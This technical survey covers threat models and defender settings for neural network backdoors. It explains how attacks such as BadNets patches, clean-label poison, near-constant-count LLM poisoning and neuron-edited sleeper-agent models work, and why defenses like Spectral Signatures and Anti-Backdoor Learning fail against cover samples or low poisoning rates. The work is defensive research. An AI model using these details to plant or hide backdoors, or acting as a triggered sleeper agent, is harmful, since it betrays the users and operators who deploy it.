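# Threat models and defender settings for neural network backdoor defense

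## Backdoors and the positions a defender can hold

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a phrase or some other property the attacker chose. On all other inputs the model works normally. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep networks in 2017 and have published many attacks and defenses since. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) observe that each defense targets a particular class of attack and usually works well only under a particular threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and what resources the defender has.

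Defenders differ in what they can inspect. A company that collected its own training images can examine them. A company that downloaded a trained model has only the model's weights, and a customer of an online service has neither the training data nor the weights.

### A digit classifier with a patch in the corner

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which uses a network that sorts MNIST's small greyscale images of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. Trained without a backdoor, the network classifies 99.5% of the images correctly. To plant a backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, brightened one or more pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. They then trained the network on the originals and copies together. They had checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary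 MNIST images, so that no ordinary digit would trigger the backdoor by accident.

Suppose the attacker labels patched 7s as 1s. The bright patch is the trigger, and 1 is the target label, the output that the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a patch that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of patched images on which the network gives the attacker's answer. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and in some runs it was slightly lower, so a buyer who tests such a network on ordinary digits has no reason to reject it. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of patched images, so the ASR was above 99.9% in every run.

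In many later attacks, the patch makes the network assign one target label to images of every class. Guo and colleagues compute the attack success rate (ASR) for this case on test images from all classes except the target. If the target label were 1 and the test set included 1s, a classifier without a backdoor would have an ASR of about 10% from classifying those images correctly. Some backdoors have no single target label. Gu and colleagues also trained a network to label each patched digit as the next digit up, and it output the attacker's chosen label on more than 99% of patched images.

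The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Its definition also varies slightly between papers. Guo and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the final, mixed training set, while Gu and colleagues divide the number of added copies by the size of the original set. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a fraction of 10% under Gu and colleagues' definition means 6,000 added copies, which make up 9.1% of the 66,000 images in the mixed set. The difference grows with the number of copies, and a fraction of 100% under their definition is a rate of 50% under Guo and colleagues'.

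A patched 7 labeled 1 is an example of dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who compares the image with its label will notice the error. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the patch on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This is harder to do well but more likely to get past a person who inspects the data.

In a language model, the trigger is usually text, and the attacker aims to produce a behavior rather than a label. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to carry out some malicious activity if a certain phrase appears. It also uses the popular name for these models, sleeper agents.

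### From data collection to use

Several people handle the digit classifier before it is used on real digits, and some are in a much stronger position than others.

If the attacker contributed images to a public collection, the natural defender is the team that trains on that collection. The team is well placed because, as the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) points out, the attacker can manipulate only the dataset, while the defender can change everything, including the data. This is also the only route in which the attacker normally has to give the defender poisoned examples. In the other routes, according to another survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), the defender is very unlikely to encounter a triggered input or a poisoned example until the attack itself.

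Many organizations do not train their own models. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, a client sends a network design to a training service and gets the trained weights back. The client tests the model on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed threshold. A malicious service only has to meet that threshold, and the patched classifier meets it easily. The client may have plenty of clean data, since it supplied the training set, but it cannot examine the data the service mixed in.

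The two surveys differ on how weak this client is. In *Backdoor Learning*, the defender's capacities shrink from third-party datasets to third-party platforms to third-party models, which puts the client of a platform in the middle. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* ranks the outsourcing client weakest, because people outsource training when they lack the expertise or computing power to do it themselves, and the same lack limits their defense. The first ranking is based on what the setting allows a defender to do, while the second also takes the defender's resources into account. A client may be free to use a defense that retrains a large model several times but lack the computing power to run it.

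After a model is released, the defender is the person who downloads it. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, describe the usual setting, in which this person gets the model from an online repository and tests it on a small set of clean images before using it. Often they also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on data for a new task. Fine-tuning on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier of US traffic signs and then retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The backdoor became much less precise but still reduced accuracy. The new classifier was right on 74.9% of ordinary images and 61.6% of images with the trigger, while the same trigger lowered the accuracy of a classifier built without the backdoor by only 2.5 points.

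Finally, a defender can act while the classifier is in use. Whoever runs it can watch the digits that come in and the answers that go out, and this is the first stage at which a real triggered input appears. A customer who rents access to somebody else's model can only send inputs and read outputs.

| Defender | Training data | Model | First chance to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that trains on collected data | All of the suspect data | Weights, and control of training | Before training |
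| Client of a training service | Own clean data, but not what the service used | Weights | On delivery |
| Team that downloads a model | None of the original, perhaps a small clean set | Weights | Before deployment |
| Customer of an online service | None | Queries only | During use |

Collaborative training fits none of these rows. Many participants train one shared model on their private data, and the server that coordinates them runs the training but is not allowed to see that data.

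### What the attacker's position leaves the defender

An attacker who slips images into someone else's dataset has to stay unnoticed. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) explains that this is why most earlier work on attacks and defenses has kept to poisoning rates of about 5% or lower. A malicious model builder does not have this constraint. The builder can poison half the training set or all of it, can arrange the poisoned examples to make the backdoor as hard as possible to remove, and need not show the data to anyone, so the downstream defender faces a stronger attack and has less to examine.

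Das and colleagues tested how this affects two existing removal methods, in over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that make a language model speak favorably or unfavorably about a chosen topic. Both methods could suppress the backdoors, but they either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required heavy computation. A defense shown to work only against someone who contributes 5% of the training data has not yet been shown to work against the attacker that people who download models have to worry about.

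Even Gu and colleagues' attack on digit recognition relied on control over training. In some runs, they had to change the training settings to get the network to learn the poisoned data, which an attacker who only contributed images could not have done.

An attack with a low poisoning rate can still be strong. Guo and colleagues recount an early face recognition experiment, with black-framed glasses as the trigger, in which roughly one poisoned example in ten thousand gave an ASR above 90%. For language models, a percentage may be the wrong way to measure poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed with dataset size.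 The largest dataset is about 43 times the smallest, so a fixed number of documents is a 43 times smaller share of it. A defense that needs the poison to make up some minimum fraction of the data therefore gets weaker as datasets grow, even if the attacker changes nothing.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Gu and colleagues already allowed for a trainer who sets the weights by hand, but Guo and colleagues left such attacks out of their 2022 survey as inflexible and of limited interest. That judgment now looks mistaken. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent, a model that acts through software tools, into a sleeper agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, adds that the method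 needs no retraining and that Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, for example through a compromised account or storage system. Even a company that trained its own model on clean data could end up with a backdoored file, and inspecting the data again would not help because the poisoning rate is zero.

Two days after that report, Microsoft researchers described how more familiar entry points apply to coding agents, which write and run software. According to *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to remote code execution, meaning the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. A team that fine-tuned its agent on a poisoned dataset still has the dataset and can search it, but a team that started from a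 poisoned checkpoint has only the weights, and searching its own fine-tuning data won't reveal the poison.

### Which positions occur in practice

There is little evidence on how common each position is. The best source is *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which reports a survey conducted between April and July 2023 of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 6.6% of participants said that third parties could access their training data. To exploit a backdoor, the attacker must also be able to send the model an input with the trigger, and the figure drops to 4.7% when that condition is added.

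These low numbers concern direct access to the final dataset. An attacker without that access can still tamper with internet data at its source. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% drew more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues note that the attacks in most of the backdoor papers in an earlier review altered 10–30% of the training data, and that this was the least common share of public data among their participants.

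The downloader's position looks much more common. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. People who fine-tune these models have the weights and some data of their own, but seldom the original training data. The most common arrangement for outsiders, at 32.8%, was to let them send queries and see only the outputs. The next most common, at 25.1%, was to give them no access. An independent auditor without special permission would mostly have had to work through queries.

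About a quarter of the survey's participants left at least one access question unanswered, and the answers predate the spread of coding agents. The questions also asked what a third party could access, so the answers describe possible attackers more directly than defenders. Still, the answers suggest that a large part of the industry could not use a defense that needs the original training data.

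### The questions that define a defender setting

A defender setting specifies what the defender has, what they can do and when they act. The defender may have the suspect training data, the finished model, both or neither, and may be able to control the training or repeat it. Their access to the model may be white-box, which lets them read its weights and internal activations, or query-only, which lets them only send inputs and read outputs. They may have clean held-out data, which are examples from outside the suspect training set that they trust to be free of poison. They may also have reference models, known to be clean or backdoored, for comparison. Defenders can act before training, during it, before deployment or while the model is running.

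Similar defenses can differ in a single assumption about what the defender has. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a defense for training on third-party data, gives the defender full control of training but no additional samples, and the defender does not know whether the dataset contains any poison. *HaS-Nets* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) also defends during training, but its defender starts with a trusted "healing" set of 2% to 15% of the full training data, which would be 1,200 to 9,000 images for the digit classifier. With this set, *HaS-Nets* reduced the ASR from over 90% to less than 15%. A team can use the method only if it can get those images, and a team that scraped everything from the web may have no good way to do so.

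Defenders may also have different kinds of reference model. One defense that Das and colleagues tested runs a second language model, presumed clean, alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. Any reasonably similar model can serve as the second one, but detecting the edited neurons in Microsoft's experiment requires a closer match. AI agents could spot the anomalous weights when researchers asked them to look, but Pogorelec reports that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights. This works if someone tampered with a clean model on its way to the user, but a clean original may not exist if the builder is the attacker.

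Some defenses also rely on knowledge of the attack, which is easy to overlook because it isn't listed among the defender's resources. Veldanda and Garg examined a method that requires the defender to know the trigger's size and location. With a real backdoor, finding these out would already be a good part of the defender's work.

### Why "white-box" and "black-box" mislead

Papers often reduce all of this to the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box, but authors apply these terms to different people and different things.

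The terms "white-box" and "black-box" can describe either the attacker's access or the defender's. Ali and colleagues use them for the attacker and add a grey-box category. Their white-box attacker has full access to the network, the training process and the data, their grey-box attacker can reach a small part of the data or the training process, and their black-box attacker has no direct access to either. Das and colleagues also use the terms for the attacker but define them differently. Their black-box attacker can poison part of the training data and has no other influence, while their white-box attacker is the malicious model builder. Guo and colleagues use the terms for the defender. In their classification, a white-box defense can read weights and activations, and a black-box defense can observe only inputs and outputs.

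If a stranger slips patched digits into a public dataset, enough to make up 2% of it, the stranger is a grey-box attacker to Ali and colleagues and a black-box attacker to Das and colleagues. The team that trains on the dataset can mount what Guo and colleagues would call a white-box defense. If the attacker instead trains the model and rents it out online, this is a white-box attack by either of the attacker-based definitions, and the customers are left with black-box defenses. A reader who sees "black-box setting" in an abstract cannot tell which of these situations it refers to, so it is safer to state who has access to what.

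### What a defense delivers

Defenders in the same position may still want different things, and published defenses pursue four main aims.

Model detection produces a verdict on whether a classifier contains a backdoor. The verdict need not identify the patch or the digit 1, and it is enough for a defender who can discard the model and get another. Trigger reconstruction produces a candidate trigger, usually with its target label. In the running example, the candidate would be a small bright pattern that makes the model classify other digits as 1s. A defender can test the candidate on the model, which makes it better evidence than a verdict alone.

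Removal produces an altered model in which the trigger no longer works. A defender can use it without first establishing that the model has a backdoor. In the study by Das and colleagues, the defender only suspects a backdoor and applies removal as a precaution. Removal succeeds if the ASR is low and clean accuracy stays close to its previous level. The second condition is needed because ruining the model would also remove the backdoor.

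Input filtering checks each input while the model is in use but does not remove the backdoor. Speed matters more here than for other defenses. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where filtering has to finish in time for the car to react.

The scores for these products measure different things, even when they look similar. A detector that catches 95 of 100 backdoored models misses five, and their triggers still work fully. A repair that cuts the ASR to 5% on all 100 models leaves each with a trigger that works about one time in twenty. Which is preferable depends on whether an attacker can try again.

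A defender who controls training can also keep the backdoor from forming. They can find and delete the poisoned examples before training, or change the training procedure to keep the network from learning the link between the patch and the label. The result is again a model, and is again evaluated by clean accuracy and ASR. Nobody further down the supply chain can use these defenses, because they require the suspect data and the ability to train on it.

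## Holding the suspect training data: Spectral Signatures and Anti-Backdoor Learning

A team that trains on outside data has access to any poisoned examples in it. The team also controls training, so it can train a network, examine how the network handled each example, and retrain. It does not know which examples are poisoned, and usually does not know how many are, or whether any are. Two well-known defenses for this setting use the network to look for poisoned examples. Spectral Signatures examines how a trained network represents each example, and Anti-Backdoor Learning measures how fast the network learns each one.

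### Outliers within a class

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume an attacker who can alter the training data and knows the network's design but does not train it. Their experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. In one attack, they added a gray pixel to pictures of planes and labeled them as birds. The bird class then contained thousands of real birds and a few hundred planes with a gray pixel.

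The method failed when applied directly to the images, because photographs of birds differ from one another by far more than one pixel. Training a network amplifies the effect of the gray pixel, because it is the best available clue that the planted images should be labeled "bird". The network's late layers turn each image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and the representations of the planes are separate from those of the birds.

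The defense has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For each class, compute the representation R(x) of every image x with that label, and the mean m of these representations.
3. Subtract m from each representation, stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and find the matrix's top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the class's representations spread out most.
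4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − m) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores in each class.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the images that are left.

The third step works because a few hundred images that all deviate in the same way add a lot of spread in one direction, and v shifts toward that direction. In the experiment with planes, the largest singular value was 1,194 for the birds alone and 1,613 with the planes added. When Tran and colleagues planted cars among the cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

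They also prove a condition under which the scores separate the two populations. Let ε be the poison's share of the class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be the largest variance that either population has in any direction. Separation follows if the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images satisfy

‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

For detection to be guaranteed, the two means must lie about 11σ apart when ε is 5% and about 35σ apart when ε is 0.5%, so rarer poison must deviate more. Poison that falls short of this separation may still stand out. Even when the means are far enough apart, the guarantee is only that some cutoff exists that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean images exceed and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned images fall below. In a class with 5,000 clean images and 5% poison, almost 250 clean images could exceed the cutoff, about as many as there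 are poisoned ones.

The measured results were better than that. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class, which they describe as 5% and 10%. In their main results with 250 images, the ASR was between 74% and 99.8% before the defense. After deletion and retraining it was at most 8.3%, in a case where a network trained on clean data also gave the attacker's label to 8.0% of the triggered images. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% throughout. In most runs, deletion removed all or all but a few of the poisoned images. The worst run left 57 of the 250, but the ASR still fell to 2%.

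To test whether a class with a lot of natural variety could hide the poison, the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and planted cars in it. The deletion removed every planted car.

### The number the defender has to supply

The fifth step needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned images. The algorithm takes this bound as an input and deletes 1.5 times that many images from every class. The defender has to guess the bound because the data doesn't provide it.

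Suppose a team assumes that at most 5% of a class of 5,000 images is poisoned. The bound is then 250 images, and the team deletes 375, even if none are poisoned. The algorithm has no step that declares a class clean, so a team with a clean copy of CIFAR-10 deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes. That is 3,750 good images, or 7.5% of the data. They are the less typical images of each class, since typical ones score low. Losing them hardly affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, but such losses might matter more to a team with few examples of a rare but important case.

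A guess that is too low leaves poisoned images in the training set. If there are 500 and the team assumed 250, deleting 375 images leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. How much harm these do depends on the attack. The 57 poisoned images left in the run described above did none, but *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports that several powerful attacks still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples.

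At high poisoning rates the method fails even with the right number. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it with 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, or 5,000 images. That is ten times as many as the "10%" of Tran and colleagues, who counted a share of one class. Against six attacks, Spectral Signatures caught between 30% and 46% of the poisoned images and flagged about 51% of the clean ones.

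The paper suggests that large or complex triggers may leave no clear spectral trace, but the method also failed on a small checkerboard patch. For attacks that change labels, a simpler explanation is that poisoned images outnumber clean ones in the target class. If the attacker alters a random tenth of the images and gives them all one label, that class ends up with about 4,500 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones. This puts ε above one half and makes the clean images as much outliers as the poisoned ones. The bound also stops making sense, because 1.5 times 5,000 is more than the number of images in any other class. The reported error rates match what deleting half of every class would produce.

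In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) study the method on models of source code. They call the presumed poisoning rate impractical because real defenders are unlikely to know it, so they delete a fixed percentage of the data instead. They also vary the method's other settings, such as the number of singular vectors. The settings used in most earlier work were suboptimal in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poison, those settings left the ASR at 100%, while a better configuration reduced it to 4.29%.

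A defender still needs some idea of the poisoning rate to choose the settings well. The larger of the study's two deletion percentages, 15%, is 1.5 times the highest poisoning rate tested. Le and colleagues also found no configuration that was best everywhere, and the good configurations for low poisoning rates differed from those for high ones. They warn that the share of poison a configuration removed was only weakly related to the ASR after retraining, so a detector that finds most of the poison has not necessarily prevented the backdoor.

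### Unlearning a backdoor during training

Li, Koren and colleagues also assume a defender who has full control of training but does not know the proportion or distribution of the poisoned data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the data, and tracked the loss, which measures how badly a model does on an example. The usual loss for classifiers is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the example's label, so a loss of zero means complete confidence in that label.

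In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs (full passes over the data). Li, Koren and colleagues argue that this weakness is hard for an attacker to avoid. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than what a cat looks like, and an attacker who makes the trigger harder to learn gets a weaker attack or has to poison more examples.

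Simply picking out the examples with low loss works poorly, because many clean images also reach a low loss before long. When the researchers took the 1% of CIFAR-10 with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of those images were poisoned. The first stage of their method therefore changes what the network minimizes:

Stage 1: the average over all examples of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ.

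Here ℓ is the loss on one example and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training raises it again. A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the label a probability of about 61%, so clean examples stay near that level, while the loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly that it drops well below the threshold anyway. After 20 epochs, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. With this change, every isolated image in the same test was poisoned.

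The second stage uses the isolated examples to undo the backdoor:

Stage 2: the average loss on the other 99% of examples, minus the average loss on the isolated 1%.

The minus sign makes the network steadily less likely to give the isolated images the attacker's label, while it keeps learning from the rest. In the experiments, 60 epochs of ordinary training on the full dataset came between the two stages to restore accuracy, and unlearning took up the last 20 of the 100 epochs.

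At a poisoning rate of 10%, the isolated 1% contains 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images, and the other 4,500 remain in the training data. The method still works because all the poisoned images in these attacks lead to the same target label, so breaking the link between trigger and label on a few hundred of them largely breaks it for the rest. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. The average ASR after the defense was 7.3% on a dataset of German traffic signs and 6.0% on part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The highest remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 was 29.8%, for an attack that combines features of existing objects into a trigger.

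Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.6% of the undefended backdoored networks but below the 89.1% of a network trained on unpoisoned data. The defense lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when used on unpoisoned data.

### A cleaned dataset and a trained model

Spectral Signatures gives the team a smaller dataset, while Anti-Backdoor Learning gives it a network. Deleting the images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates is not enough to produce a clean dataset. In a test with the basic patch attack at a poisoning rate of 10%, Li, Koren and colleagues deleted the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, and the ASR stayed at 100%. Using the same images for unlearning lowered it to 3%. Deletion worked better when they isolated 20% of the data, but retraining on the rest still left an ASR of 11%.

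Spectral Signatures gives the team a cleaned dataset, which it can use to train other architectures, publish or hand to a customer. Somebody can also check the deleted examples by eye. After Anti-Backdoor Learning, the team still has a poisoned dataset, and anyone who later trains on it in the ordinary way will get a backdoor. However, Anti-Backdoor Learning needs only one training run, compared with two full runs for Spectral Signatures, and its isolation step adds less than 10% to the training time on CIFAR-10.

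Anti-Backdoor Learning also depends on the poisoning rate, though less explicitly. It assumes that the isolated share of the training data is much smaller than the poisoned share. If the isolated share is larger, the isolated set must contain clean images, and the network unlearns those too. The method therefore needs a lower bound on the amount of poison, unlike Spectral Signatures, which needs an upper bound.

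The method tolerates high poisoning rates. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned and only 1% isolated, it lowered the ASR of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. At 70%, two of the four attacks kept an ASR above 60%, though few people would want to use a dataset with that much poison. The method also worked with 1% isolated and 1% poisoned, where the highest remaining ASR among six attacks was 13.4%, but it has trouble at lower poisoning rates.

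### Poison that does not stand out

Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, retested Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data isolated. The isolated set contained 95% of the poisoned images when 5% of the data carried a patch trigger, but only 2% of them when 0.3% did. At the lower rate, it held about three of the 150 poisoned images, so nearly all of the 2,500 images the network had to unlearn were clean.

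The attack was hardly weaker with 150 images, which gave an ASR of 99% without a defense. This counts against the claim by Li, Koren and colleagues that stronger attacks are easier to detect. Their claim fits the attacks they compared at a 10% rate, but an attack can succeed almost every time and still use too few examples for the network to learn them noticeably early.

An attacker can also deliberately slow the learning of the backdoor by adding cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Because their labels contradict those of the poisoned images, the network learns the ordinary images first. Against such an attack, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated none of the poison at either rate, and at the 5% rate the undefended ASR was 82%. In 2021, Li, Koren and colleagues had left open how an attacker could keep the loss high without controlling training.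 Cover samples do this and require access only to the data.

Clean-label poison, which leaves labels correct, is mainly a problem for Spectral Signatures. The method relies on mislabeled images, such as planes labeled as birds, and an attacker who alters only pictures of birds adds none. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the method on a clean-label attack. The test favored the defense by giving it the poisoned class and letting it flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the 100, and in the best case it found about half. The representations of the poisoned images were barely separated from those of the clean ones.

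Anti-Backdoor Learning can do better here, because a trigger may be quick to learn even when the labels are correct. Li, Koren and colleagues used it to reduce the ASR of two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 0.1%. When Guo, Pintor and colleagues retested the method on another clean-label attack, it isolated 93% of the poisoned samples at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 1% at a 0.3% rate. The method's success seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on whether the labels are correct.

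Both methods have difficulty with triggers that cover the whole image. When Li, Koren and colleagues used Spectral Signatures to pick out the most suspicious 1% of images, it did well on two attacks with compact triggers and poorly on four whose triggers spread over the image. Their own method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, had more trouble than usual with an attack that blends a second image into the first, perhaps because clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

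### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Backdoor attacks on language models can work at much lower poisoning rates. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they trained produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text for its size, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. In fine-tuning too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

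Spectral Signatures takes an assumed number of poisoned documents as input and deletes 1.5 times that many. If attackers need roughly the same number of documents in every dataset, a defender can assume a few hundred, and the deletions would be a negligible share of a dataset of billions of words.

Finding the poisoned documents is the hard part. Their share of the training data falls by a factor of about 22 from the smaller model to the larger one. If the separation condition carried over to text, the clean and poisoned means would have to lie about 4.7 times as far apart for the same guarantee. Ordinary training text also has no class labels. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are only 0.5% of the dataset, but sorting by class raises their share to about 5% of the target class. A defender with a collection of web pages would need another way to sort them that gathers the poison in one place.

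Anti-Backdoor Learning would need to isolate a different share of the data. One percent of the larger model's 260 billion training tokens is 2.6 billion, while the 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000. Even if the isolated set included all of them, the model would have to unlearn more than 6,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one. The defender could isolate a fixed number of documents instead, but then the ranking by loss would have to be almost perfect. The model also may not learn the poison first. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents were scattered at random through training, and the model learned the backdoor only after training on enough of them.

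Neither defense was designed or originally tested for this kind of training, so these calculations show where the published settings stop making sense, and a redesigned version might do better. Souly and colleagues call for defenses that work against a constant number of poisoned samples. They also point out that holding the data gives the defender an advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model with methods the attacker did not foresee. In some of their smaller experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

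### Clean examples in place of a guess

Many newer methods require a set of examples that the defender knows to be clean, instead of a guess at the poisoning rate. The defender can use the scores of these examples to set the threshold.

Li, Chen and colleagues propose PSBD, which uses dropout to switch off a random part of a network's units. With enough units off, a backdoored network often changes its prediction for a clean image but tends to keep its prediction for a poisoned one. For each image, the defender takes the probability of the class that the network predicts without dropout, then subtracts that class's average probability over three runs with dropout. A small difference makes the image suspicious. The defender uses the clean images to help choose the dropout rate and to set the threshold, flagging every training image whose difference is below the 25th percentile for the clean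 images.

The clean images need no labels, but their number equals 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, Li, Chen and colleagues detected 99.4% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 13.6% of the clean ones. With their threshold, the defender would lose a quarter of the clean training images if these scored exactly like the clean reference images, compared with 7.5% in the Spectral Signatures example.

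*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer clean images but requires labels. The defender has 30 clean images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10. Like Spectral Signatures, SCR starts with the representations produced by a network trained on the suspect data. Spectral Signatures subtracts the class mean from each image's representation, while SCR subtracts the weighted average of the 30 clean representations that is closest to it. An unusual but clean image of a bird may resemble a mixture of several reference birds, so little remains after the subtraction. A trigger should remain, because none of the reference images contains it.

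For each class, SCR then estimates whether many of these remainders shift in a common direction. In classes whose shift is far larger than is typical for the dataset, it flags the images that lie further along the shift than clean references would. Across three image datasets and up to twelve attacks on each, it found more than 99.5% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean images. After deletion and retraining, the average ASR was below 1%. SCR deleted nothing from datasets without poison, whereas Spectral Signatures always deletes some images when its bound is above zero.

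Both main changes contributed to this. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the mean of the clean references instead of a tailored average, detection on their hardest dataset (200 classes) fell from 99.8% to 44.4%. Without the step that singles out suspicious classes, SCR wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. That step assumes a single target label. The attack by Gu and colleagues that turns every digit into the next one would poison all the classes, so perhaps none would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

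In their comparison, PSBD found only 74% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and almost none from two of the clean-label attacks. Every method that uses clean images received 30 per class, so PSBD had 300, compared with 2,500 in its original evaluation. Some of the drop may come from the attacks and some from the smaller clean set, but the comparison does not separate the two.

| Method | Clean examples required | Assumption about the poison | Output |
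|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | None | An upper bound on its amount | Cleaned dataset |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | None | Much more of it than the isolated share | Trained model |
| PSBD | Unlabeled, equal to 5% of the training set | Predictions for it survive dropout | Cleaned dataset |
| SCR | 30 labeled per class | A single target label | Cleaned dataset |

"The defender has the training data" therefore covers two different settings. Of the nine methods that Yang and colleagues compared, seven used clean images. An eighth, a successor to Spectral Signatures called SPECTRE, was given the target class and the exact number of poisoned images. The ninth, FLARE, used only the suspect data. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 97% of the poisoned images from four attacks, 88% from a fifth, and less than 10% from the other seven.

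One person could check 300 images in an afternoon to make sure they are clean. That would work for patched 7s with the label 1, but it works less well for poison that people cannot recognize. Le and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could pick out only 4.45% of the poisoned code. In several of the clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues used, one image in ten of the target class is poisoned. If a team could not see the trigger and drew its 30 references at random from that class, it would put about three poisoned images into its clean set.

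## Holding a finished classifier and some clean images: Neural Cleanse

A team that downloads a finished classifier cannot search the training data for poison. The best-known defense for this setting is *Neural Cleanse* (2019), in which Wang, Yao and colleagues assume the defender has the trained network, a set of correctly labeled images and enough computing power to test and modify the network. The defender does not need reference models or an estimate of the poisoning rate. The method is meant to detect whether the classifier has a backdoor, reconstruct the trigger, and stop it from working.

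### Searching for the smallest trigger

For a digit classifier without a backdoor to label every kind of digit as 1, much of each image would have to change. If a bright patch triggers the label 1, changing a few pixels is enough. The smallest change that gets all images classified as the target label can't be larger than the attacker's trigger, because the trigger is itself such a change. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label that takes an unusually small change to reach.

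A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a color for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. This number determines how far the pattern replaces the original:

new pixel = (1 − m) · original pixel + m · Δ.

For each label y, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here x′ is a clean image with the candidate trigger added, f is the classifier, and ℓ is the usual classification loss for the label y. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, and λ sets how heavily size counts.

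An attacker's mask often contains only zeros and ones, but allowing fractional values lets the defender use gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each value would affect the total, then adjusts all the values slightly to lower it. Computing these gradients requires the weights, so a customer with only query access needs a different search method.

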